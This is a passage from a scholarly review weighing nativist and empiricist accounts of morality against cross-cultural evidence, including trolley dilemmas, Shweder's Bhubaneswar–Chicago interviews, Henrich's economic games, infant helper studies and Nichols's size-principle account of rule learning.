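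Curry and colleagues weaken the test, though, by adding that people may condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with some greater cooperation. They explain the Chuuk's admiration for open theft in roughly this way, saying that respect for toughness outweighed respect for property. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory, given that some anarchists reject deference and some utilitarians see nothing special about kin. Curry and colleagues replied that these people are outliers and that their survey was designed to find whole societies like them.

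Even if every society accepted all seven values, people would still have to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the values, but their impression was that family came before group in some and after it in others. The ranking can matter a great deal in cases of revenge. Earlier research they cite found that vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38.

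The list also leaves out much of what people moralize. Bloom mentions sex and the treatment of the dead, and Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mention the Indian norm against killing cows. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust. Curry and colleagues expect to explain many sexual norms through cooperation eventually, but they admit that sexual morality is poorly understood. Homosexuality and divorce, on which Pew found some of its widest gaps between countries, are not among the seven behaviors, and coders who look only for those seven will not find others. More generally, *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether categories that researchers choose in advance can cover the moral concerns of non-Western societies.

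Widespread norms about kin and property, like other universals, fit both nativism and empiricism. Curry and colleagues attribute morality to both instincts and inventions. In their reply to critics, they also hypothesize that people have several innate adaptations for cooperation, rather than only a general device for acquiring norms like the one Sripada and Stich proposed. If so, each kind of morality should have partly separate genetic influences and brain structures. Testing for these could help decide between nativism and empiricism, which the 961 paragraphs cannot do.

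### One ranking, many levels of approval

Trolley dilemmas allow a more exact comparison, because everyone judges the same act. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers in ten languages from 70,000 visitors to a website, with at least 200 people from each country. Each visitor saw three cases in which one person's death saves five. In Switch, flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Footbridge, someone is pushed into the trolley's path. In Loop, the switch sends the trolley onto a side track that curves back toward the five, but it hits one person on the way, whose body stops it.

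Averaged across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. This is a fairly simple form of agreement, since three cases can be ranked in only six ways, but 42 countries would not have produced the same ranking by chance.

Approval of the sacrifice itself varied much more. Americans were far more willing to choose it than people in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan among the least willing Eastern ones, so the usual comparison of Americans with Chinese or Japanese people exaggerates the difference between West and East.

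In Loop, the one person's death is arguably a means of saving the five, as it is in Footbridge, but nobody has to push anyone. The gap between Switch and Loop therefore comes closest to isolating the distinction between means and side effects, which moral grammarians consider a candidate universal. That gap was small and about the same size in all countries with large samples. The gap between Loop and Footbridge, which adds physical force, was about twice as large and varied from country to country.

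Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain the shared ranking better than cultural norms do. That seems reasonable, but those processes need not be specifically moral. People everywhere learn that shoving someone hurts them, and how people represent causes and intentions in general might account for the rest. An innate moral principle would also explain the ranking.

The sample limits how far the result generalizes. Among the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They also leaned left and secular. Young, educated men who enjoy online moral puzzles may resemble one another across borders more than they resemble older people in their own countries, which would make countries look more alike than they are. An earlier project with smaller samples found a clear preference for Switch over Loop in 11 of 19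 countries. In six others the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and in two it was slightly reversed. *Small-scale utilitarianism* tested the dilemmas in a farming population in Nicaragua, very different from the website's usual visitors, and found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more.

### Questionnaires about values and everyday behavior

The World Values Survey asks people to rate contested acts, including homosexuality, abortion, divorce, cheating on taxes, taking a bribe and avoiding a fare on public transport. A middle rating is ambiguous, because one person may give divorce a 5 because they think it is always slightly wrong, and another because they think it is fine for some couples and terrible for others.

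The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions from the survey to draw the map named after them. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and what children should learn. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about homosexuality, trust, happiness, signing petitions and whether economic security should come before having a say. Factor analysis, a statistical procedure, weights the answers to capture as much of their shared variation as possible, and a country's position on each axis is the weighted sum of its average answers.

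The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map shows that Sweden is both more secular and more inclined to self-expression than most of the world. Distance on the map is only a rough guide to moral disagreement, because only two of the ten survey questions behind it ask whether an act is justifiable. Two countries may be far apart mainly because people in one are more likely to trust strangers and sign petitions, and two countries that are close together may still disagree about abortion.

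The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2, measures moral concerns more directly. People rate how well each of 36 statements describes them, with six statements for each of six concerns. The concerns are those of moral foundations theory, except that the questionnaire splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they earned). *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari) describes a first trial of a pool of statements with 840 people in the United States and India. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that the researchers later tested candidate statements in the United States, Ecuador and China, and chose the final 36 after 3,902 people in 19 nations rated 50 statements. Purity varied most with culture, and people in less WEIRD societies endorsed it more.

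Atari's team also found that the relations among the concerns differ between populations. People in two countries might value purity and loyalty equally on average, but in one country those who care most about purity might also care most about loyalty, while in the other the two concerns might be unrelated. The most influential concerns in this network of relations also varied by population.

Such differences are compatible with a fixed set of innate foundations, since each culture may connect the foundations in its own way. But they make it harder to infer the foundations from answers to the questionnaire. Researchers wrote its statements to fit six categories, so finding that answers sort into those categories is weak evidence that the mind is organized the same way.

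The Global Study of Everyday Norms covers smaller matters than abortion or purity, and these make up most of moral life. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) describe the study in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. It combined 15 behaviors, such as kissing, laughing, talking and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate the scenarios were on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If they saw a problem with a scenario, they also chose whether the main one was that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense.

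Asking about specific scenarios can reveal differences that a general question about values would miss. A society might be strict about kissing but relaxed about loud talking, and the pattern of differences between societies does vary by behavior. Respondents often called kissing and flirting vulgar but seldom said this of talking. A single scale from strict to permissive would therefore misplace many societies. The scenarios also cover norms that few people would call moral in a narrow sense, but these fit the broad definition wherever people disapprove of breaking them.

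### Proposed causes of the differences

Awad and colleagues tested whether moral judgments vary with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. Earlier experiments in Western countries had found that people place less trust in someone who endorses sacrificing one person to save five. Losing trust should matter more where friends are hard to replace, so people there should be less willing to endorse the sacrifice. Across the 23 countries with data, approval did rise with relational mobility, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The association remained after controlling for wealth, religiosity and individualism. However, the Asian countries accounted for most of it, and nobody had yet shown that endorsing the sacrifice makes people less trusted in societies with low mobility.

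Kinship may also explain some of the moral variation between societies. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the medieval Western Church weakened Europe's extended families by forbidding marriage between cousins and other relatives. They found that populations with longer exposure to that Church now tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers. The same year, the economist Benjamin Enke reported that societies with a history of tight extended families tend to stress shame, revenge and loyalty to the group, while those with looser families tend to stress guilt and rules that apply to everyone.

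Trade might affect moral norms in a similar way to loose kinship, because merchants have to deal with people who aren't relatives. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, examined the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. In groups that had money and traded with other communities, stories put more emphasis on trust, helping others, universal moral values, and guilt, shame and anger. He describes the evidence that markets caused part of this difference as tentative. Folklore also reflects what people liked to tell stories about, and a society may tell many stories about honesty because theft is common there.

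If these explanations are right, moral variation is partly a response to circumstances. An empiricist can say that children in trading towns learn different lessons, and a nativist can say that the same innate concerns develop differently there. Curry and colleagues expect something like the nativist account, with people valuing most the forms of cooperation they need most.

### Related societies, translations and rating habits

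All these correlations have a problem that Francis Galton raised in the 1880s. Neighboring societies copy one another, and many descend from the same ancestors, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If ten villages founded by the same migrants all forbid cousin marriage and trade by sea, they may provide only one independent case of the two practices occurring together.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If *n* societies fall into groups of *m*, and societies in the same group resemble one another with correlation *r*, they provide about as much information about the overall average as

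*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent societies. With 60 societies in six groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this is 60/3.7, or about 16. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, though they acknowledge that it doesn't remove it. For the kinship theory the problem is severe, because the countries that shared the medieval Western Church also shared trade, laws, books and wars. Finding a norm in every region is less vulnerable, since recent borrowing is unlikely to explain it. But even a worldwide norm could be a very old lesson that everyone's ancestors passed on.

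Language differences also make survey answers harder to compare. Researchers usually check a translation by having someone else translate it back, as Awad and colleagues did. This catches mistakes, but a word can be translated back correctly and still sound harsher in one language than in the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing societies that share a language. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic version of the everyday norms survey, and their ratings still differed.

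People also use rating scales differently. Suppose people in two countries hold the same views, but those in one country favor the ends of a ten-point scale and give divorce a 9 and bribery a 1, while those in the other favor the middle and give them a 7 and a 3. Comparing only the divorce ratings would suggest a moral difference where there is none. Researchers can instead compare how each country rates an act relative to other acts, as Haslett and colleagues did with the World Values Survey. But if one society really is more lenient about everything, this method would miss that. In the everyday norms survey, people in more developed societies tended to spread their ratings more widely across scenarios. They may draw sharper distinctions between good and bad behavior, or they may just be more comfortable with the ends of the scale.

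Most of the people in that survey were students. In the 54 societies with enough student respondents, Eriksson and colleagues found that the average ratings of students and of the full sample correlated at 0.98 across societies. This offers limited reassurance, because students made up most of the full sample and were partly being compared with themselves. Older people who aren't students might rate behaviors such as flirting at a funeral quite differently.

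## Field experiments and studies of children

Surveys record how wrong people think an act is, but usually not why. To find out why, researchers can interview people about a case, then change a detail and ask again, or they can have people divide real money. They can also test children of different ages to see when their judgments begin to resemble those of the adults around them.

### Morality and custom in Bhubaneswar and Chicago

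Dwyer based her argument for innateness on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work on how children distinguish moral rules from conventions. His test is whether an act would still be wrong if the local authority allowed it. As an essay in Boston Review explains, three-year-olds say that a teacher could make it okay to talk during nap time but not to pull another child's hair. Similarly, children in devout Mennonite communities think that some rules, such as keeping Sunday as the Sabbath, apply because they are in the Bible, while rules against hurting people would apply anyway. Turiel holds that healthy people in all cultures make this distinction.

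Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged this claim in *Culture and Moral Development* (1987). They conducted about 600 interviews with children and adults in Bhubaneswar, a temple city in eastern India, and in the Hyde Park neighborhood of Chicago. The interviews covered 39 short cases. The researchers asked whether each act was wrong and whether it would be all right to change the rule if most people in a society wanted to.

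People in both cities condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog and a father who broke a promise to his son. They disagreed about many other cases. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar thought it a very serious wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. The Americans condemned a husband who beat his wife for going to the movies without telling him after he had warned her not to, but many of the Indians did not.

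The answers about changing the rules were a bigger problem for Turiel's theory. People in Bhubaneswar thought no society could vote away rules about food, mourning or the conduct of widows. Shweder and his colleagues found little sign that these people regarded any of the rules as mere conventions. They suggested that the idea of convention comes from societies that see social life as an agreement among individuals.

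Anthropologists have reported similar views elsewhere. Boston Review quotes Anita Jacobson-Widding, who asked the Manyika of Zimbabwe for their word for morality. They gave her *tsika*, which they translated as "good manners," and lying, farting and stealing all violated it. But lacking a separate word for morality is weak evidence that people don't distinguish it from manners. The Tseltal speakers whom Hauser and Abarbanell tested also lacked equivalents for some English moral terms, but they could still judge the dilemmas.

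Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year, in *Morality: Its Structure, Functions, and Vagaries*, that many of the 39 cases seemed harmless only to the Americans. Many Hindus in Bhubaneswar believed, for example, that fish stimulates sexual desire, so a widow who eats it might have an affair and offend her dead husband's spirit. They also believed that a son who ate chicken too soon after his father's death could endanger his father's soul. Someone in Chicago who shared these beliefs might well condemn the same acts. If so, people in the two cities agreed that harming others is wrong but disagreed about what harms them, like the two villages that disagreed about fishing during a festival.

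This is a good explanation of the chicken and the fish. It is less convincing for the beating, where everyone could see who got hurt. People there seem to have disagreed about whether a husband has the authority to punish his wife.

To get around the problem of hidden beliefs, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias wrote stories about offensive but harmless acts for *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). In one, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, which Prinz also uses, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. The researchers told the stories to 180 children and 180 adults in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife, including people of high and low social status in each city. They asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would be acceptable in a country where it was customary,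 and whether anyone had been harmed.

Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal choice. Most other people, especially those of low status, treated them as moral wrongs. Among people who moralized, how much a story bothered them predicted their judgment better than whether they thought the act was harmful. The differences between groups remained after the researchers excluded everyone who said someone was harmed. Judgments varied more by social class than by city, another reason not to treat a national average as the morality of a whole country.

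Hidden beliefs about harm therefore can't explain all the disagreement, although some people may have felt that eating a dog was risky without being able to name a victim. The result fits Prinz's account of purity as well as it fits moral foundations theory. It is stronger evidence against the idea that people everywhere morally condemn only harm and injustice.

Turiel's authority test also has problems. It assumes that official approval doesn't affect judgments of moral wrongs, but *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies judged a wrong less severely if local authorities approved of it, or if it had happened long ago or far away. People may still distinguish morality from convention as a matter of degree, since they can judge an act less severely without finding it acceptable.

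People can also disagree when they understand the facts the same way. In a dilemma described in Boston Review, Mike is carrying the rings to a friend's wedding when his wallet is stolen, and he can get there only by taking a stranger's bus ticket. Most American adults and children say he shouldn't take it, because it would be unjust to the stranger. In the Indian city of Mysore, 85% of adults and 98% of children say he should. They recognize the harm to the stranger but consider it small compared with the damage to the wedding, and they stress Mike's obligation to his friend. The two groups rank the same two concerns differently, which could happen whether people learn the concerns or are born with them.

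### How much intentions matter

Many psychologists believed that people everywhere take the reasons for an action into account when they judge it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this in eight small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and in two Western communities, one urban and one rural. They gave everyone versions of the same stories about theft, poisoning a well, hitting someone and eating forbidden food. In one story, a man takes another person's bag from a market, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own.

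People in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse for theft, poisoning or hitting someone, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some, people thought a man who put poison in a well, believing it was safe, was nearly or exactly as bad as one who knew it was poison. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the pattern familiar from industrialized societies may reflect norms that developed fairly recently rather than an inherent feature of moral judgment.

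The study also included stories in which one man hits another for various reasons. In one he is defending himself against a man with a knife, and in another he has to get past someone blocking the way to a dangerous fire. People in every society accepted some reasons, including these two, as reducing the man's blame.

Five years later, the study's first author rejected one interpretation of these results, that each society has its own general level of concern with intentions (Barrett and Saxe, 2021, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*). Barrett and Saxe pointed out that the importance of intentions varied only modestly between societies, and no more than it varied between acts. Differences in how societies judged the particular acts accounted for about twice as much variation. This last comparison is less direct evidence than it seems, because two societies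 could disagree about how bad theft is while agreeing about whether intentions matter. The stories about hitting are better evidence for their view.

In Madagascar, many people believe that incest brings crop failures and the deaths of children, even when the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people there nevertheless understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. They think about intention and blame, but they are much more troubled by what incest could mean for society as a whole. Barrett and Saxe note that when someone breaks a neighbor's bucket, the same people expect an apology and compensation if it was an accident, but a village assembly and punitive damages if it was deliberate.

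Americans ignore intentions in some cases too. Adults with no legal training give little weight to intentions when someone breaks a law with an arbitrary threshold, such as a speed limit. In American law, the owner of a wild animal is responsible for the injuries it causes even if the owner could not have foreseen them. Apparent indifference to intentions may also be a stricter idea of reasonable care. People who depend on scarce water may think nobody should put any substance in a shared well, even one they believe is harmless.

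Some differences between societies do seem to be real. Cameron Curtin and colleagues reanalyzed the ten-society data in 2020 and found that people excused accidents and mistakes less in societies with tighter kinship. They also searched ethnographic records and found rules of strict liability, which impose the same penalty whether or not the harm was intended, in 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information. Most of these rules concerned killing. Barrett and Saxe warn that such rules are only part of a society's morality. The Gikuyu of Kenya, for instance, have strict liability for killing but make subtle judgments about people's honesty, generosity and self-control.

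These results bear on the prediction that innate structure would make some moralities absent even where they could work. Evolutionary models suggest that cooperation can be stable even if people respond only to visible actions and their results. Yet Barrett and Saxe found no evidence of a society that ignores mental states in all its moral judgments. This supports nativism only weakly, because people have reasons to learn to notice intentions even outside morality. Knowing whether someone meant to do something helps predict what they will do next. Some theorists, including Heyes, think people learn even the ability to understand other minds.

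The results also count against a version of moral grammar in which each society sets the importance of intentions high or low with a single parameter. If that were right, people should weigh intentions consistently across acts, but they excuse one kind of accident and punish another. A theory could account for this with a separate parameter for each kind of act, but it would rule out less with each one it added.

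### Economic games in fifteen small-scale societies

Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists used games to study what people do with money, rather than what they say in interviews. The fifteen small-scale societies they studied included foragers, herders, farmers and whale hunters. They published the full results in 2005 as *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*. People in all the societies played the Ultimatum Game, usually for at least a day's local wages. In some societies, people also played the Dictator Game, in which the second player cannot reject the offer, or a public goods game, in which the experimenter increases whatever players put into a common fund and divides it equally among them.

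Average offers in the Ultimatum Game ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Hadza of Tanzania made low offers and often rejected them. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half. The researchers attributed this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates a debt and lowers the recipient's standing.

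People did not behave as purely selfish players would in any of the fifteen societies. Trade and cooperation beyond the family, which Prinz also points to, explained a substantial part of the variation between societies. An individual's wealth, age or sex did not consistently predict how they played, which suggests that people were following their community's norms rather than responding to their own circumstances.

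The association with trade and cooperation rests on only fifteen societies, which the researchers ranked on both measures from their own knowledge of them. In a later round, they measured market exposure as the share of food that people bought. People in communities that bought a larger share again made higher offers.

The Orma, herders in Kenya, recognized the public goods game as *harambee*, their practice of collecting money for projects such as schools, which may explain why they contributed generously. This also supports Baumard and Sperber's objection to such games, because an Orma player who thinks of a school fund and an American student who thinks of a puzzle are not quite making the same decision. But if people apply local rules to an unfamiliar game, how they play is still evidence of those rules, even if it doesn't measure a general sense of fairness.

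With a simple parameter, a nativist can explain differences in generosity more easily than refusals of large offers. A rule about how much to share could have a high and a low setting, but neither would lead someone to turn down an offer of 60%, whereas a learned norm about gifts and debts would. Moral foundations theory can still account for the refusals, since under it communities can combine concerns about reciprocity and rank in their own ways.

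### Infants and helpful puppets

Adults in every society have had years to learn its norms, which is why many nativists look to infants for evidence. The best-known experiment is Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom's *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill while a "helper" pushed it up or a "hinderer" pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the infants both characters. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, infants preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer.

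*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* points to conspicuous events in the original videos that infants could have responded to instead of the helping. In particular, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants might like any character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations by varying the bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that infants preferred helpers when the climber looked toward its goal, which would make the goal easier to recognize.

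Other laboratories had trouble finding infants' preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone received detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015), Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues failed twice to reproduce that result, once while following the original methods as closely as possible.

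*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later repeat of the hill experiment by 37 laboratories on five continents, as part of a project called ManyBabies. The researchers, who included Hamlin, fixed their methods and analysis in advance. They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis, all aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Of the infants who saw a climber helped or hindered, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down, and 55.85% of infants chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

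The size of the study makes this hard to dismiss as bad luck. If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the standard error of the first figure is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 284) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percentage points. A true preference of 55% would have been about two standard errors away, which makes it unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A true preference of 65% would have been about five standard errors away. The original figure for the two age groups together was 93%.

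Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in the hill experiment may be absent, weaker than earlier work suggested, or slower to develop. They did not rule out that infants prefer helpful characters in situations the study didn't test. They also had to exclude almost half of the infants they tested, which shows how hard it is to get a clear choice from a six-month-old.

Newer work has not settled whether infants prefer helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested 141 infants over video calls in three experiments. The infants watched puppets return a lost ball or take it away. In the first experiment, they looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. In the other two, some puppets helped four times and hindered once, or the reverse. Only one of the planned analyses showed a preference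 for the more helpful puppet when the inconsistent act came last, and none did when it came first.

Woo and colleagues say that reviews combining many studies, including failures, still find that infants prefer helpful characters overall. Unlike the ManyBabies result, these reviews depend on which results laboratories publish, but they also cover many situations besides the hill. A modest preference that appears in some situations and not others would fit most of the evidence.

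Even a strong preference would be only modest evidence for moral nativism. A six-month-old has spent many hours with people who fed and comforted her, and could have learned to like characters who help. She could also prefer a helper without judging that the hinderer did wrong. If a single lapse in five acts can make the preference disappear, it is very different from adult moral judgment, although adults' judgments may still develop from it. The failed replication therefore removes an important argument for early innate morality, but it is not direct evidence that morality is learned.

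### How children acquire local norms

Children have a lot of relevant experience before they make clear moral judgments. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, write that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, which suggests some response to distress. By their first birthday, infants both help and hit other people, and their families react with strong encouragement or disapproval. By their third birthday, children protest when a puppet destroys someone's property and show guilt about their own misbehavior. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it.

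The order of these events fits Prinz's account of how moral attitudes develop but doesn't establish it, because an innate ability could also take three years to develop. Many researchers who study these changes are constructivists, who think that children work out moral views from their dealings with other people, rather than having them from birth or simply copying their parents. Constructivism can explain why children sometimes reject their elders' morality, which both nativists and those who emphasize parental teaching have tended to neglect. It counts as empiricism, as this report uses the term, if the child's reasoning is domain-general, though not every constructivist would accept that it is.

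Similarities across cultures remain after children begin to make moral judgments. Dahl and Srinivasan, citing 2026 research by Yazdi and colleagues, claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. Children differ more over whether people may use force to defend their honor or because an authority ordered it. Prinz describes much the same pattern among adults. Being hit hurts everywhere, so children could easily learn the shared judgment from experience.

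Studies of fairness show change with age more clearly. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States for *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015). An experimenter set out candy for two children sitting face to face. One child could accept the division, or reject it so that neither got any. The division sometimes gave that child one candy and the other child four, and sometimes the reverse.

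In all seven societies, children came to reject getting less than their partner by middle childhood. Children in only three, Canada, Uganda and the United States, also came to reject getting more, and they did so at later ages. Rejecting the larger share requires a larger sacrifice, since the child gives up four candies to avoid getting more than a partner who would get one.

A nativist might reasonably say that the aversion to getting less is innate and that some societies extend it into a norm against getting more. But a child who has often felt cheated might also learn to refuse a smaller share, and the refusal may come from envy rather than a judgment that the division is wrong. The aversion to getting more looks more like a moral norm, and it is the one that varied across societies. The Ugandan result is a reason not to treat it as simply a WEIRD trait. These results don't show that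 children in the other four societies lack a norm of fairness. They may think it is fair to accept what an experimenter gives them, or that destroying food to make things equal is wasteful.

Bailey House and colleagues linked children's behavior more directly to adults' norms in *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development* (2020). They studied eight societies, ranging from urban ones in cities such as Berlin to Hadza foragers. Adults chose whether to give something up to benefit another person, and others in their society said which choice was right. What people in a society considered right predicted how generously its adults behaved.

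Children faced similar choices, and some first heard an adult describe one option as right and the other as wrong. Children became more responsive to these statements in middle childhood, at roughly similar ages in all eight societies. Their sharing began to differ between societies over the same period. An earlier study by House's group found that young children in six societies made fairly similar choices about costly sharing, and that older children's choices moved toward those of local adults.

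The direction of this change is good evidence that children learn the content of their community's sharing norms. Hadza and German children become more like the adults around them, and genes alone could not plausibly move each group toward its own adults' norms. Serious nativists don't deny this. House and colleagues would expect the similar timing of the children's growing responsiveness if people share a psychology for norms, and the timing fits Sripada and Stich's proposal of an innate mechanism with no innate norms. It would also fit Heyes's suggestion that people learn the mechanism, if children in all eight societies met similar demands at similar ages. Children everywhere spend more time with peers and take on more responsibility as they grow older.

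House's experiment also comes closest to testing whether some norms are easier to learn than others, because the experimenters could tell children that either option was right. But both options were ordinary ways of dividing things that most children have encountered, so the experiment can't show whether children would struggle to learn a more unusual norm, such as deferring to the weak.

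## Whether moral rules can be learned without innate moral content

Children's sharing becomes more like that of the adults around them as they grow up, but this doesn't explain how a child learns a general rule from a few corrections. According to the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, general learning isn't enough to produce such a rule. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks it is, and he has worked out what an efficient learner would conclude from the corrections children hear. Language models provide a different kind of evidence, since they draw many moral distinctions that nobody programmed into them.

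### The size principle

Most moral rules forbid an act without requiring people to stop others from doing it. Suppose a girl hears "don't take Maya's crayons." She could think this means only that she mustn't take them, or that she mustn't let anyone take them. Taking the crayons breaks both rules, so watching adults scold children who take them doesn't logically exclude either. Moral grammarians suggest that something innate leads children to the narrower rule.

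Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that children could learn moral rules without innate moral content by using the "size principle", which psychologists had already used to explain word learning. Theresa Lopez, a co-author, describes a word-learning study in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018). Three- and four-year-olds who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian thought it meant dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three Dalmatians thought it meant only Dalmatians. If the word meant any dog, it would be odd for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

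To apply this to rules, suppose that examples of violations come at random from everything a rule forbids. If the rule forbids *size* equally common kinds of conduct, any one kind has a probability of 1/*size* of being the next example. For *n* independent examples, all of which the rule forbids,

P(examples | rule) = (1/*size*)^*n*

If the rule permits any of the examples, the probability is zero.

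Suppose the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of act, and the wide rule covers the same 10 plus 10 ways of letting the harm happen. A child sees adults object to five acts, all of which fit the narrow rule. The probability of these examples is 1 in 100,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 3,200,000 under the wide one, so they are 2^5 = 32 times as probable under the narrow rule. A child who began with no preference should now be about 97% confident in the narrow rule. Even a child who had thought the wide rule ten times as likely should now favor the narrow one by 3.2 to 1. But if adults then scold someone for letting another child take the crayons, the narrow rule can no longer be correct.

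Nichols's theory predicts that people's rules will depend on the complaints they heard as children. Hauser and Abarbanell tested rural Mayans, who judged allowing a harm as harshly as causing it. If Nichols is right, children in such villages should hear more complaints about people who stand by and allow harm. Researchers could check this by recording conversations in Tseltal.

The same reasoning could explain why people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm caused as a side effect. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make her cry. If adults object only to the first kind of act, the size principle favors the narrower rule against intended harm.

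What adults object to is therefore crucial. In *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, May (2023) reports that recorded conversations with children support Nichols, because adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Children would have to hear enough complaints about omissions to learn rules against them, but not so many that they broadened all their other rules too.

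The assumption that examples come at random from everything the rule forbids is also doubtful. Toddlers are rarely in a position to prevent anything, and their parents mostly react to what the children do. The first five scoldings would probably be for acts, whichever rule the parents had in mind. Both rules would predict those scoldings about equally well, so the ratio would be close to 1 instead of 32. To learn that the rule is narrow, the child would also have to notice cases in which someone let a bad thing happen and nobody objected.

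### Experiments with invented rules

Nichols and colleagues showed people examples of others breaking an unfamiliar rule, then asked whether new cases broke it too. People who had seen only harmful acts extended the rule to other harmful acts, but not to failures to prevent the same harm. Participants extended it to such failures only if their examples had included some.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) noted that people had inferred a narrow rule from a single example of someone causing an outcome. The size principle can't easily explain this by itself, since one example favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1 in the case above. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned to expect narrow rules because most of the rules they know are narrow, though an innate bias toward narrow rules would also explain the result.

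Researchers call the expectation that a new rule will be narrow an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If every bag of marbles you have opened held marbles of a single color, one blue marble from a new bag suggests that the rest are blue. Similarly, someone who has found that nine rules in ten are narrow would start with odds of 9 to 1 that a new rule is narrow, and a single example would raise them to 18 to 1. Adults could have acquired the expectation this way, so their quick inferences don't show that it is innate.

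Another experiment, in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, tested whether people infer from evidence that a group's norms apply only to that group. Many psychologists think children instead assume this from an early age. The researchers showed 480 adults and 120 children an island with two kinds of creature, Glerks and Hibbles. Some of each wore ribbons, in equal proportions. Participants then saw four ribbon-wearing Glerks who had broken an unknown rule, and had to work out what the rule was and whether it also covered Hibbles.

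If the rule forbids everyone to wear ribbons, seeing four violators who are all Glerks is more surprising when Glerks are rarer. The probability that four violators picked at random will all be Glerks is 0.2^4, or 0.16%, if Glerks make up 20% of the islanders, and 6.25% if they make up half. Fu (2023) recounts in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* that adults tended to think the rule covered only Glerks when Glerks were a small minority. This tendency was no longer robust when the two groups were equal in size, and it disappeared when everyone on the island was a Glerk.

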